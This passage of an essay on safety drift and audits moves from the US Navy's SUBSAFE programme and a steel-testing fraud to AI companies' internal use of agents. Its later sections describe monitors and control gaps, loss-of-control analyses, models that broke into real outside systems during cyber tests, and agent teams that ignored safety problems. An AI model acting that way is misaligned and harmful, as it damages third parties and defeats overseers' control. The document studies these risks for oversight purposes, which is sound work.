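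The Navy had some warning about the joints. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During her last stay in a shipyard, staff tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the ship. They found that 14% were substandard. The Navy let her sail without testing the rest, and if those had the same defect rate, about 400 of them were substandard too.

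### A narrow scope and a rule about evidence

SUBSAFE covers only keeping water out of a submarine and making sure the submarine can recover if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Leveson thinks this narrow scope makes the extra rigour practical and easier to accept. The Navy defines which structures, systems and parts matter for these two purposes and applies the SUBSAFE rules to any work on them.

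The central rule requires what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning a statement of fact that someone can verify from an observation, measurement or test. For example, the Navy will not certify a weld without a signed record of it, however good the weld is. Thresher's investigators had found that records of work on the submarine were incomplete and sometimes missing. The rule also excludes probability estimates, because they are usually impossible to verify.

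Three separate offices share the decisions. A programme manager is responsible for a submarine's cost, schedule and quality, but can choose only among designs that an independent technical authority has approved. A safety and quality office runs SUBSAFE and audits the work. Any of the three can stop a certification until the others resolve its objection.

Sullivan describes technical authorities approving waivers and deviations from SUBSAFE requirements after assessing the risk, so Leveson's claim that the Navy has waived the requirements for only one submarine in more than 45 years is too strong. He says they treat these as exceptions, so the Navy still differs from NASA, which had thousands of waivers for the Shuttle.

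Initial certification covers design, materials, fabrication and testing, and ends with sea trials. Designers and senior managers routinely go along on the trials, so they have a personal interest in the result. If anyone later opens up a certified system, it loses its certification until they record the work, test it and sign for it. Crews and shipyards also inspect critical parts for wear and corrosion at set intervals, and the Navy can forbid a submarine to dive if they miss an inspection.

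### Audits that reach headquarters

The Navy audits both submarines and organisations. A certification audit samples the evidence and installed equipment on one submarine after construction or a major overhaul. A functional audit examines an organisation's policies and procedures and includes watching people work. Schaffer (2015), in *The US Navy's Submarine Safety Standards*, reports that every firm authorised to work on submarines gets a functional audit every two years and stays on the approved list only if the results are satisfactory. Staff from shipyards and other field organisations can also evaluate the headquarters that runs the programme, and its managers must correct the problems the audit finds.

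According to Leveson, the Navy audited only individual submarines until 1986. It changed this after discovering that SUBSAFE itself had drifted. In 1984 the Navy ordered an evaluation of the whole programme, and in 1985 it set up an independent safety office, whose audits found discrepancies. SUBSAFE components were also involved in incidents and breakdowns. A senior review group then looked at the submarine facilities, and the loss of Challenger made its work more urgent. Sullivan says the reviewers found complacency "fostered by past success", and that people had begun to treat standards as goals instead of requirements.

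This is evidence against the objection that drift is visible only in hindsight, because the Navy looked for drift and found it without having lost a certified submarine. However, Sullivan gives no measurements, so it is unclear how far or how quickly standards had slipped.

### Why a review needs a date

Management of change misses drift because nobody proposes it, and an investigation starts only after something has gone wrong. Somebody therefore has to inspect the safeguards on a fixed schedule. The schedule also means nobody has to argue for a review during a long run without accidents, when managers are least likely to want to pay for one.

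A simple model shows how much the interval matters. Suppose a control fails at random at a rate of *r* times a year and nobody notices. Every *T* years a review finds the failure and restores the control. The probability that the control has failed by time *t* after a review is 1 − e^(−*rt*). Averaging this over the whole interval gives the share of the time for which the control is not working:

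1 − (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*)

If *r* is 0.2, the control works for five years on average before it fails, and the formula gives these results:

| Time between reviews | Share of the time the control is not working |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 9% |
| 2 years | 18% |
| 5 years | 37% |
| 10 years | 57% |

American and European chemical law allows at most five years between scheduled reviews. When reviews are frequent, the share is roughly *rT*/2, because controls that fail do so, on average, about halfway between two reviews.

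Scheduled reviews cannot replace reviews triggered by a change or an incident. The by-pass at Flixborough was in place for only two months, so a yearly review would have had about a one-in-six chance of falling within that time.

The model assumes that the failure rate is constant, although a budget cut or a new manager could raise it. It also assumes that repairs are immediate and complete, and that people do not behave differently because a review is coming. Above all, it assumes that the review finds every failure. If a yearly review overlooks half of the failures present each time, the control is out of action about 23% of the time instead of 9%. That 23% is roughly what a perfect review every three years would give. More frequent reviews will not help with a kind of failure that reviewers cannot recognise.

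### Thirty-two years of false test results

A foundry in Tacoma, Washington, owned by Bradken since 2008, was the Navy's leading supplier of high-strength steel castings for submarines. The Navy required tests of the steel's strength and toughness to make sure it would survive events such as a collision. According to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022), the foundry's director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, falsified results for 32 years. The fraud covered more than 240 batches, about half of the castings the foundry made for the Navy, and affected 30 submarines.

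*Feds* (Johnson, 2020) reports that a metallurgist whom the company was preparing to replace Thomas when she retired discovered it in 2017. Thomas told an investigator that she might have changed the results because the Navy wanted some tests done at −100°F (−73°C), which she thought was "a stupid requirement". Prosecutors did not allege that any submarine part had failed. But by early 2022 the Navy had spent nearly $14 million, including the cost of 50,000 hours of engineering work, assessing the parts and the risk.

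Sixteen two-yearly reviews would fit into those 32 years. If each had an independent one-in-five chance of catching the fraud, the chance of all 16 missing it would be about 1 in 36. A fraud that lasts this long therefore suggests that the checks shared a weakness. SUBSAFE's evidence rule requires a verifiable record, and Thomas supplied records that looked right.

The foundry may also have fallen outside the two-yearly audits. Schaffer explains that these concentrate on firms that repair and maintain submarines, and that suppliers of new material are exempt because the purchasing process is supposed to ensure they comply. NASA (2002), in a report on what it could learn from the submarine programme, describes other checks on suppliers. A shipbuilder audited its critical suppliers intensively, and a Navy audit programme focused on how suppliers controlled their processes.

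A fairly small check might have exposed the fraud. Investigators later compared the company's internal records with the results that Thomas had certified. Half of the batches had falsified results, so if an auditor had made the same comparison for five batches chosen at random, the chance of picking no falsified ones would have been 1 in 32. An auditor could also have sent samples of the steel to another laboratory.

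That kind of comparison did catch another supplier, the distributor Bristol Alloys. A customer checking one part asked both Bristol and the mill that had made the metal for the same record, and the two copies did not match. Bristol had been altering records to cover later orders, and its owner went to jail. At Tacoma, the same firm made and tested the steel, so there was no second copy elsewhere.

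Two more of Schaffer's cases involved no dishonesty. A military specification for pipe relied on a commercial standard, which over the years made some tests optional and dropped others. Distributors took this to mean they could skip those tests, though the military specification still required them. The Navy's inspectors made the same mistake, and untested pipe went into critical systems on submarines.

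In the other case, a metal supplier used to add aluminium at the start of melting to replace what burned off. It stopped because workers cut off that end of the ingot anyway. But nobody told the worker who did the cutting to remove more, so some weak metal reached customers. The supplier took its test samples from further along the ingot, where the metal was sound. Each part of the process looked normal, as with the two copies of the daily order over northern Iraq. A reviewer would have had to follow one ingot from the furnace to the test bench to see the problem.

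False certificates have also harmed customers outside the submarine programme. The Fabricator's *NASA points to metals fraud for satellite failure* reports that an aluminium company falsified thousands of certificates for hundreds of customers over 19 years. NASA blamed the company's faulty material for two failed satellite launches that cost more than $700 million.

### How audits go wrong

Leveson describes how people tidy up before an audit and return to their usual habits afterwards. SUBSAFE comes close to building this into its procedure, since every organisation audits itself and corrects what it finds before the Navy's team arrives. The self-audit is useful because comparing its findings with the Navy's shows how well an organisation knows its own weaknesses. But it also makes the Navy's visit a poor guide to how the organisation normally works. Unannounced visits, or records chosen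 from the middle of the two-year period, would be a better guide.

Another problem is that a company that hires its own auditors can replace them, which gives them a reason to go easy on it. Even independent auditors may check only the documents, because that is easier than checking the work. *Auditing of AI* (2024), which reviews older kinds of audit for lessons, warns that box-ticking can create a false sense of security and so raise the risk of an accident. Auditors who never visit have little besides documents to examine. The Navy used its first fully remote audit to keep work going during the Covid pandemic, but DVIDS's *NNSY Auditors Answer the Call to Support the Corporate Special Emphasis Programs* includes the comment that this was "not a preferred method".

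Leveson's alternative is a "participatory audit". The people whose work is under review help to write the audit's rules, and some of them join the team. For the other members, she prefers experts from elsewhere in the organisation to an outside audit firm. The team discusses problems and possible solutions on the spot instead of sending a report later, and nobody uses the findings to punish or grade employees. The team audits every level of management. It also tests what people know about safety, since managers may overestimate how much people have learned from training.

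She bases much of this on SUBSAFE. A typical Navy audit team has 20 to 30 people, about 80% of them from other SUBSAFE facilities and the rest from headquarters. Members take what they learn back to their own workplaces. The team assumes that the organisation complies with the requirements and then tries to confirm it. If a finding is not a clear violation, the team must label it an "operational improvement".

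This approach should work well for honest mistakes, because people are more willing to discuss them if they do not expect punishment, but it is less suited to fraud. Thomas might have easily satisfied a team that assumed compliance and included colleagues of the person responsible. The Navy's Portsmouth shipyard has a sensible compromise. According to NASA, managers there do not punish honest mistakes, but they can discipline a worker who fails to report one.

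Leveson also argues that most people care about safety and do not want to hurt others. That may have been true of Thomas, who seems to have thought the cold test was pointless, much as the AWACS controllers saw no point in handing over helicopters. People with good intentions can still disregard a requirement they consider useless. An auditor could ask staff which tests they consider unnecessary. For each one, the auditor could then explain why it is required, ask the technical authority to reconsider it, and check its results more closely in the meantime.

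### The loss record

Sullivan counts 16 American submarines lost to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. Leveson lists 15. Since 1963 the Navy has lost one, the Scorpion, which was not SUBSAFE-certified and sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which runs the programme, states that no certified submarine has been lost.

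Scorpion was due for a major overhaul in 1967. To get her back into service quickly during the Cold War, the Navy shortened the overhaul and deferred her SUBSAFE inspections. She also went without changes the Navy had judged necessary after Thresher, including a better system for blowing the ballast tanks in an emergency. SUBSAFE's higher standards had added to the pressure by making critical parts, such as seawater piping, harder to get.

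In one chapter, Leveson attributes the loss of Scorpion to waivers, writing that the Navy set its requirements aside for this one submarine and lost it within a year. In another, she writes that the most likely cause was one of Scorpion's own torpedoes exploding on board, while others have blamed a Soviet attack. Weapons are outside SUBSAFE's scope, and Sullivan told Congress that the evidence pointed to causes that SUBSAFE would not have mitigated. Because the cause is disputed, that conclusion is uncertain, and the loss does not prove that waiving the requirements sank the submarine.

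The average of one loss every three years also makes the change after 1963 look sharper than it was. Twelve of Leveson's 15 losses had happened by the end of 1944. Only three came between then and the start of SUBSAFE, about one every six years, so the rate had already fallen by more than half. The Navy lost one more submarine between the start of SUBSAFE and 2010, where her chart ends. If those four losses had fallen at random between 1945 and 2010, the chance of at least three coming before SUBSAFE would be about 7%. The figures suggest a real improvement but do not rule out luck.

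An accident in January 2005 tested the programme's purpose more directly. The submarine San Francisco, then 26 years old, ran head-on into an underwater mountain. One crew member died and the bow was severely damaged, but the pressure hull stayed watertight, the emergency system for blowing the ballast tanks worked, and the submarine returned to port under its own power.

Even if the improvement is real, other things may have caused it. Submarine design advanced after 1963, a separate and equally strict organisation oversaw the reactors, and the whole force shared a military discipline and a single kind of vessel. SUBSAFE also includes much more than audits. In annual training, for example, headquarters staff listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. No comparable fleet went without the programme, so we cannot tell from the loss record how much the audits contributed.

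SUBSAFE covers flooding but not fire, so researchers could use Navy records to compare the two on the same submarines with the same crews. If flooding incidents fell much more than fires after 1963, general improvements in discipline and training would be a less convincing explanation. Researchers could also look for a similar difference after the audits expanded in 1986. They would have to allow for changes in fire safety, especially after a serious fire on the submarine Bonefish in 1988.

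### Could a competitive industry copy it?

Leveson believes most of SUBSAFE would transfer to private industry. About 40,000 people work under the programme, many of them for private contractors, so commercial firms can evidently follow its rules. The programme also survived the early 1990s, when orders for new submarines fell from five a year to one every two years. That drop threatened the survival of Electric Boat, which built only submarines.

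But these contractors sell to a customer that insists on the rules and pays for them. NASA found the SUBSAFE office relatively immune to budget pressure, and summed up the reason as "no certification, no submarine". A company that delays a product for a safety review may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. The Navy has no commercial competitor with looser standards, though a delay may be costly. NASA had no commercial rival for the Shuttle either, but it still gave up the warrant holders it had modelled partly on SUBSAFE.

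A regulator, insurer or major customer could reduce this disadvantage by demanding the same reviews of every competitor. Finding equivalents to the Navy's auditors would be harder, because most of them come from other organisations in the same programme. In a competitive industry, their counterparts would be engineers from rival firms, who might learn trade secrets. A large company could send staff from one site to audit another, but they would have the same employer and schedule pressures as the people they audited. Specialist audit firms avoid that problem but may depend on their clients for income.

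There may also be too few people qualified to do the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, acknowledges such a shortage in the AI industry. It notes that independent product-testing laboratories grew once there was enough demand for them, and that government approval requirements helped create that demand. The Navy used a similar incentive in 1996, when its shipyards ran short of capacity, by letting more firms qualify for submarine work if they passed its audits.

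## AI agents inside AI companies: applying the argument now

Leading AI companies use their own models to write software, run experiments and do part of their safety research. A model that works on a long task with little supervision is called an agent. The safety control structure around it consists of the engineers who give it work, the people who review its code, the software that monitors it and the managers who set its permissions. In October 2026, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, told investors that its models write a growing share of its code and that its monitoring does not cover every deployment, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

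AI companies compete hard and work fast, so Rasmussen's cost and effort gradients ought to affect them too. But they have used AI agents internally for only a few years, and they keep most of the relevant records private. The evidence so far consists of analyses of possible failures and a few snapshots of actual ones.

### An imaginary company

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed a generic AI developer whose engineers use a coding agent. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes to the company's systems in time to prevent serious harm. They assumed that the company already restricted what the agent could reach, monitored its work, and normally had a person review its code before accepting it. They then applied three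 methods:

| Method | What the analyst looks for | Starting material |
|---|---|---|
| STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) | Gaps in a planned control structure | Published safety policies, company reports and laws |
| STPA | Control actions that could become unsafe | A diagram of controllers, commands and feedback |
| FRAM, Hollnagel's method | Ordinary variations in work that could combine into a hazard | The links between six functions, such as writing code and reviewing it |

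One hazard in the STPA analysis is that the safeguards do not match what the model can do. For example, safety staff might stop an agent too late because the warning was slow to reach them or the decision needed too many approvals. The published material mentions a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. An agent that takes a step every ten seconds would take 180 steps in that time. Every part could be working as specified when this happens, as in the English chemical plant where the reactor overheated.

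### Controls with no named owner

For the STECA analysis, Carlucci and colleagues combined the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with other public sources into one description of how a developer controls its agents. They found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies in this description. It was fairly detailed about the controls closest to the agent, such as the sandbox that limits what the agent can reach, but much vaguer about who makes the rules.

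The documents named no person or team for four duties: looking after the access policy, assessing catastrophic risk and summarising the results each quarter, pausing or restricting agents, and reporting incidents. For four other controls, including the sandbox and the list of commands an agent may run without asking, the documents named a mechanism but not who wrote its rules. They named someone who could temporarily widen the agents' use before an audit, but nobody with the matching power to narrow it.

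The lack of a rule-keeper matters because a sandbox is only as strict as its permissions. If staff keep granting exceptions, it can become much looser without anyone altering the sandbox itself. Code review would not reveal this, because reviewers judge each change separately and nobody judges their combined effect. In the Flixborough section's example, the same weakness let three projects, each acceptable on its own, together overload a relief system.

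These findings are about published documents. Investigators of the Black Hawk shootdown could establish that the liaison post was vacant, but an AI company may have an owner for every control without publishing that. The findings therefore show what outsiders cannot check, not that a control has drifted or is weak. A company could settle most of these questions by publishing a list of roles.

### When every safeguard loosens together

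The FRAM analysis comes closest to Rasmussen's argument. The people who set policy at the imaginary company shape four other activities at once: how engineers use the agent, what the agent may do, how reviewers check its code, and what the monitors flag. Carlucci and colleagues describe how all four could weaken over weeks or months as staff grant exceptions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review requirements unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but pressure to be productive, tiredness of false alarms and growing trust in the agent influence them all. Carlucci and colleagues call this correlated control drift, and it results in safeguards that were supposed to back each other up missing the same problems.

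Removing a monitoring rule because it has raised no alerts can be a sensible decision based on poor evidence. If a rule is meant to catch something that happens about once in five years, there is about an 82% chance that it will raise no alerts in its first year, so a year without alerts is almost no reason to remove it.

Practice can also weaken without anyone changing a rule. Suppose a company's reviewers have 50 hours a day between them and agents submit 200 changes a day, which allows 15 minutes for each. If the number of changes doubles every six months and the number of reviewers stays the same, after two years they will have 56 seconds for each change, though the company can still truthfully say that a person reviews every one.

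Carlucci and colleagues describe two other ways review can lose its independence. As agents write more of the company's tests and documentation, their habits become the standard by which people judge later code. This gradual shift resembles what happened at Alaska Airlines, where the schedule changed along with the practice. Reviewers may also read the agent's explanation of a change before the code and end up confirming the agent's account. This second weakness isn't drift, because it would exist from the first day.

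Carlucci and colleagues did not observe any of this. FRAM is meant for studying work as people actually do it, but the researchers had only public descriptions of how it should be done. They used a language model to suggest some of the candidate patterns, discarded two that did not hold up, and said that other analysts might reach different results. Correlated drift in AI companies is therefore still a hypothesis, though its mechanism is plausible.

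Companies could test the drift hypothesis with records that Carlucci and colleagues want auditors to see: the number and age of permission exceptions, the time between an alert and a response, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the quality of a sample of reviews. If second reviewers found that the first reviewers missed a growing share of faults as exceptions accumulated, that would be good evidence of drift. If the share stayed level while the amount of code grew several times over, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. Because some of these figures could help an attacker, Carlucci and colleagues suggest giving the full data to an auditor in confidence and publishing only totals.

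### When the model changes overnight

Staff tune monitors and review rules to the behaviour of a particular model, so these controls may stop fitting on the day the company replaces that model. Carlucci and colleagues warn that this could happen if a company starts using a new model internally before it finishes testing the model or updating the monitors.

A new model needs a different remedy from gradual drift. Somebody decides to install it and knows the date, so management of change can catch it. Under Carlucci and colleagues' constraint, the company must either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the new model to what the existing ones can cover. A yearly review alone would be a poor defence. If a company replaces its model every 12 weeks and needs four weeks to retune its monitors, the monitors are out of date a third of the time, or two-thirds if it replaces the model every six weeks.

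Model development seems to be speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, interviewed Anthropic employees and analysed internal data that the company supplied between mid-August and late October 2026. It estimated that the models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, and METR's researchers disagreed on some points. Even if models are not replaced more often, faster progress means that controls tuned six months ago were tuned to a much weaker model.

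### Does STAMP carry over to AI?

An earlier study, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), used STAMP to list ways in which people could lose control of a system containing AI. The people in charge might underestimate what the AI can do, depend on it too much to switch it off, or respond too slowly. They might also relax the rules after a quiet period that was due to luck, which is Marais and Leveson's complacency loop. Barrett and colleagues follow Leveson in recommending regular audits and management of change.

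The study's detailed analysis covers humans who directly control a system that contains AI. It leaves out managers, regulators and teams of agents, although most of the drift in the earlier cases happened at the management and regulatory levels. The worked example is a hypothetical intelligence agency whose agents scan chats for bomb threats, so it adds no observations either. Sean Fillingham worked on both this study and Carlucci's, so the agreement between the two studies is not independent.

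Barrett and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work for an AI much more capable than the people controlling it. In its favour, they note that a chief executive already controls an organisation of thousands whose combined intelligence far exceeds one person's. They add that if control turned out to be impossible, designers could still learn from the analysis that they should not build the system.

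Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, favour STAMP but treat its usefulness for AI as an open question. A model learns much of its behaviour from examples, so the analyst has less of a specification to check than for a valve, whose behaviour an engineer can specify in advance. Kroll, Smart and colleagues also warn that the more detailed a STAMP analysis becomes, the more easily people may take passing it as proof that the system is safe. Carlucci and colleagues had a related problem with FRAM, which assumes that technology varies little, and had to drop that assumption for the agent. FRAM also assumes that everyone is trying to do the job properly, so it would not cover an agent that deliberately worked against its controls.

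These doubts mostly concern the agent. How the model learned does not affect whether a named person can order a pause, or whether anyone counts the permission exceptions. The organisational part of the method should therefore transfer better than the part used to predict what a model will do.

### What METR's reviews found

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examined the part about models that act against their developer's intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher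 risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

This is evidence that the controls were weak at one date, and only a comparable earlier review could show whether they had weakened. The review was also light, relying only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it removed nothing. But if the main protection is the models' limited capability, a new model could remove that protection without any drift in the controls.

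METR's second review, in November, also found that catastrophic risk was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. A new threshold may be an improvement, but anyone comparing these reports over the years will have to track the threshold and the models separately, as Krasnovsky did with his retry limits.

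A blog post on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights two other changes. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the automatic filters meant to prevent help with chemical and biological weapons. It had not noticed the gap earlier because it had no working feedback on whether the filters were functioning. A monthly test might have shortened the gap to a few weeks. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The higher rating is the closest thing to a measured trend, but more capable models could explain it even if no safeguard had loosened.

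### Tests on the real internet

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' real computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

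The earliest incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. Its first search, of about 141,000 test records, had missed a set of records that included this incident. A later search of 481 million records found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, it had concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

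The control was weak because it relied on the tests being isolated, which the instructions repeated but nobody had effectively checked. All four incidents came from the same partner's tests, so one mistake could affect them all. Nothing in this account indicates drift, since the misconfiguration may have been present from the first day. Evidence that the partner had once checked the isolation and then stopped would suggest drift. A program could have checked the isolation directly by trying to reach an outside address before every test and cancelling the test if it connected. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

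### When safety is nobody's job

When no owner was named, Carlucci and colleagues could not tell whether there really was none. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when there is no owner, using teams made up only of AI agents, in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient.

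The two goals were incompatible, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500, so even a program that treated only 27 patients, all of them with sepsis, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished program was safe and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as someone else's. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy was to put one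 agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

The experiment compares two ways of organising the work, not changes over time, so it shows a weak control rather than drift. The teams' programs were also cheaper, and the researchers themselves chose a single agent as the standard. Still, they ran each arrangement repeatedly, typically about 30 times, which no accident investigator can do. The results support naming an owner, at least for teams of agents, though people may respond differently.

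The results are also relevant to sudden mismatch, although the researchers did not set out to test it. With another model, Sonnet 4.6, the same kind of team scored only about one point below the single agent. The gap did not consistently grow or shrink with capability, since Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another. If a company upgraded the model in a team that had worked well, it could not predict the effect from tests of the new model working alone.

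### The pause commitments

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities. The company removed its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks.

The case for the change is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to less careful rivals. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks every developer should have to do. It also adds a risk report every three to six months and lets Anthropic's leaders, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust veto a big advance in capabilities at certain points. The company has since said it supports a coordinated and verifiable slowdown.

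Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that people had relied on for important decisions. Mowshowitz calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can alter it at any time. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz also relays criticism from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who contrasted the dropped commitments with the company's huge spending on computing power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with a list of costly steps the company had taken for safety, including delaying a model.

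Anthropic's leadership made this change openly, so it isn't drift in the sense of many small adjustments that nobody adds up. It could still be an example of competition changing a safety standard, as Rasmussen would expect. But a company would make the same change if it had honestly concluded that pausing while rivals continued would do no good. Anthropic's later behaviour is better evidence. If it delays profitable models because of its risk reports while rivals go ahead, the critics' reading becomes less convincing.

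Kroll and colleagues describe a practice that helps explain the purpose of the old commitments. Engineers who keep large websites running agree with management in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. A target of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Once a site has used up its budget, the engineers postpone new features. Managers can overrule this, but the practice is designed to make that difficult. The decision to stop is easier to defend because people made it before they were under pressure, and Anthropic's new policy gives up some of that advantage. But error budgets work partly because an unreliable website hurts the company that runs it. Where such limits go against a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues think the pressure to adopt them may have to come from outside, for example from regulators.

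### Who has to look again

Most of the new rules require companies to describe their safeguards or report incidents. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The European Union's code of practice requires developers to evaluate and reduce systemic risks. Carlucci and colleagues find that current rules do not generally require the operational figures that would show whether safeguards still work.

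Illinois goes further and is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Six companies have also agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 under a voluntary accord with the White House, as Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They could withdraw from the accord without breaking a law.

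METR has tried out a recurring review. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR (2026) later wrote that repeating such company-wide assessments looked much more promising than the usual practice of assessing a single model at its public release. METR has an interest in that conclusion because it does the assessments, but it accepts no compensation from the companies other than access to their models.

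Anthropic has since given METR's researchers the same access as employees. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". A typical SUBSAFE audit team has 20 to 30 people, who check work against requirements that the Navy has refined since 1963. Six people without such requirements would have to decide for themselves what to examine, but with regular figures on exceptions, alerts and review quality, they would at least know where to start.
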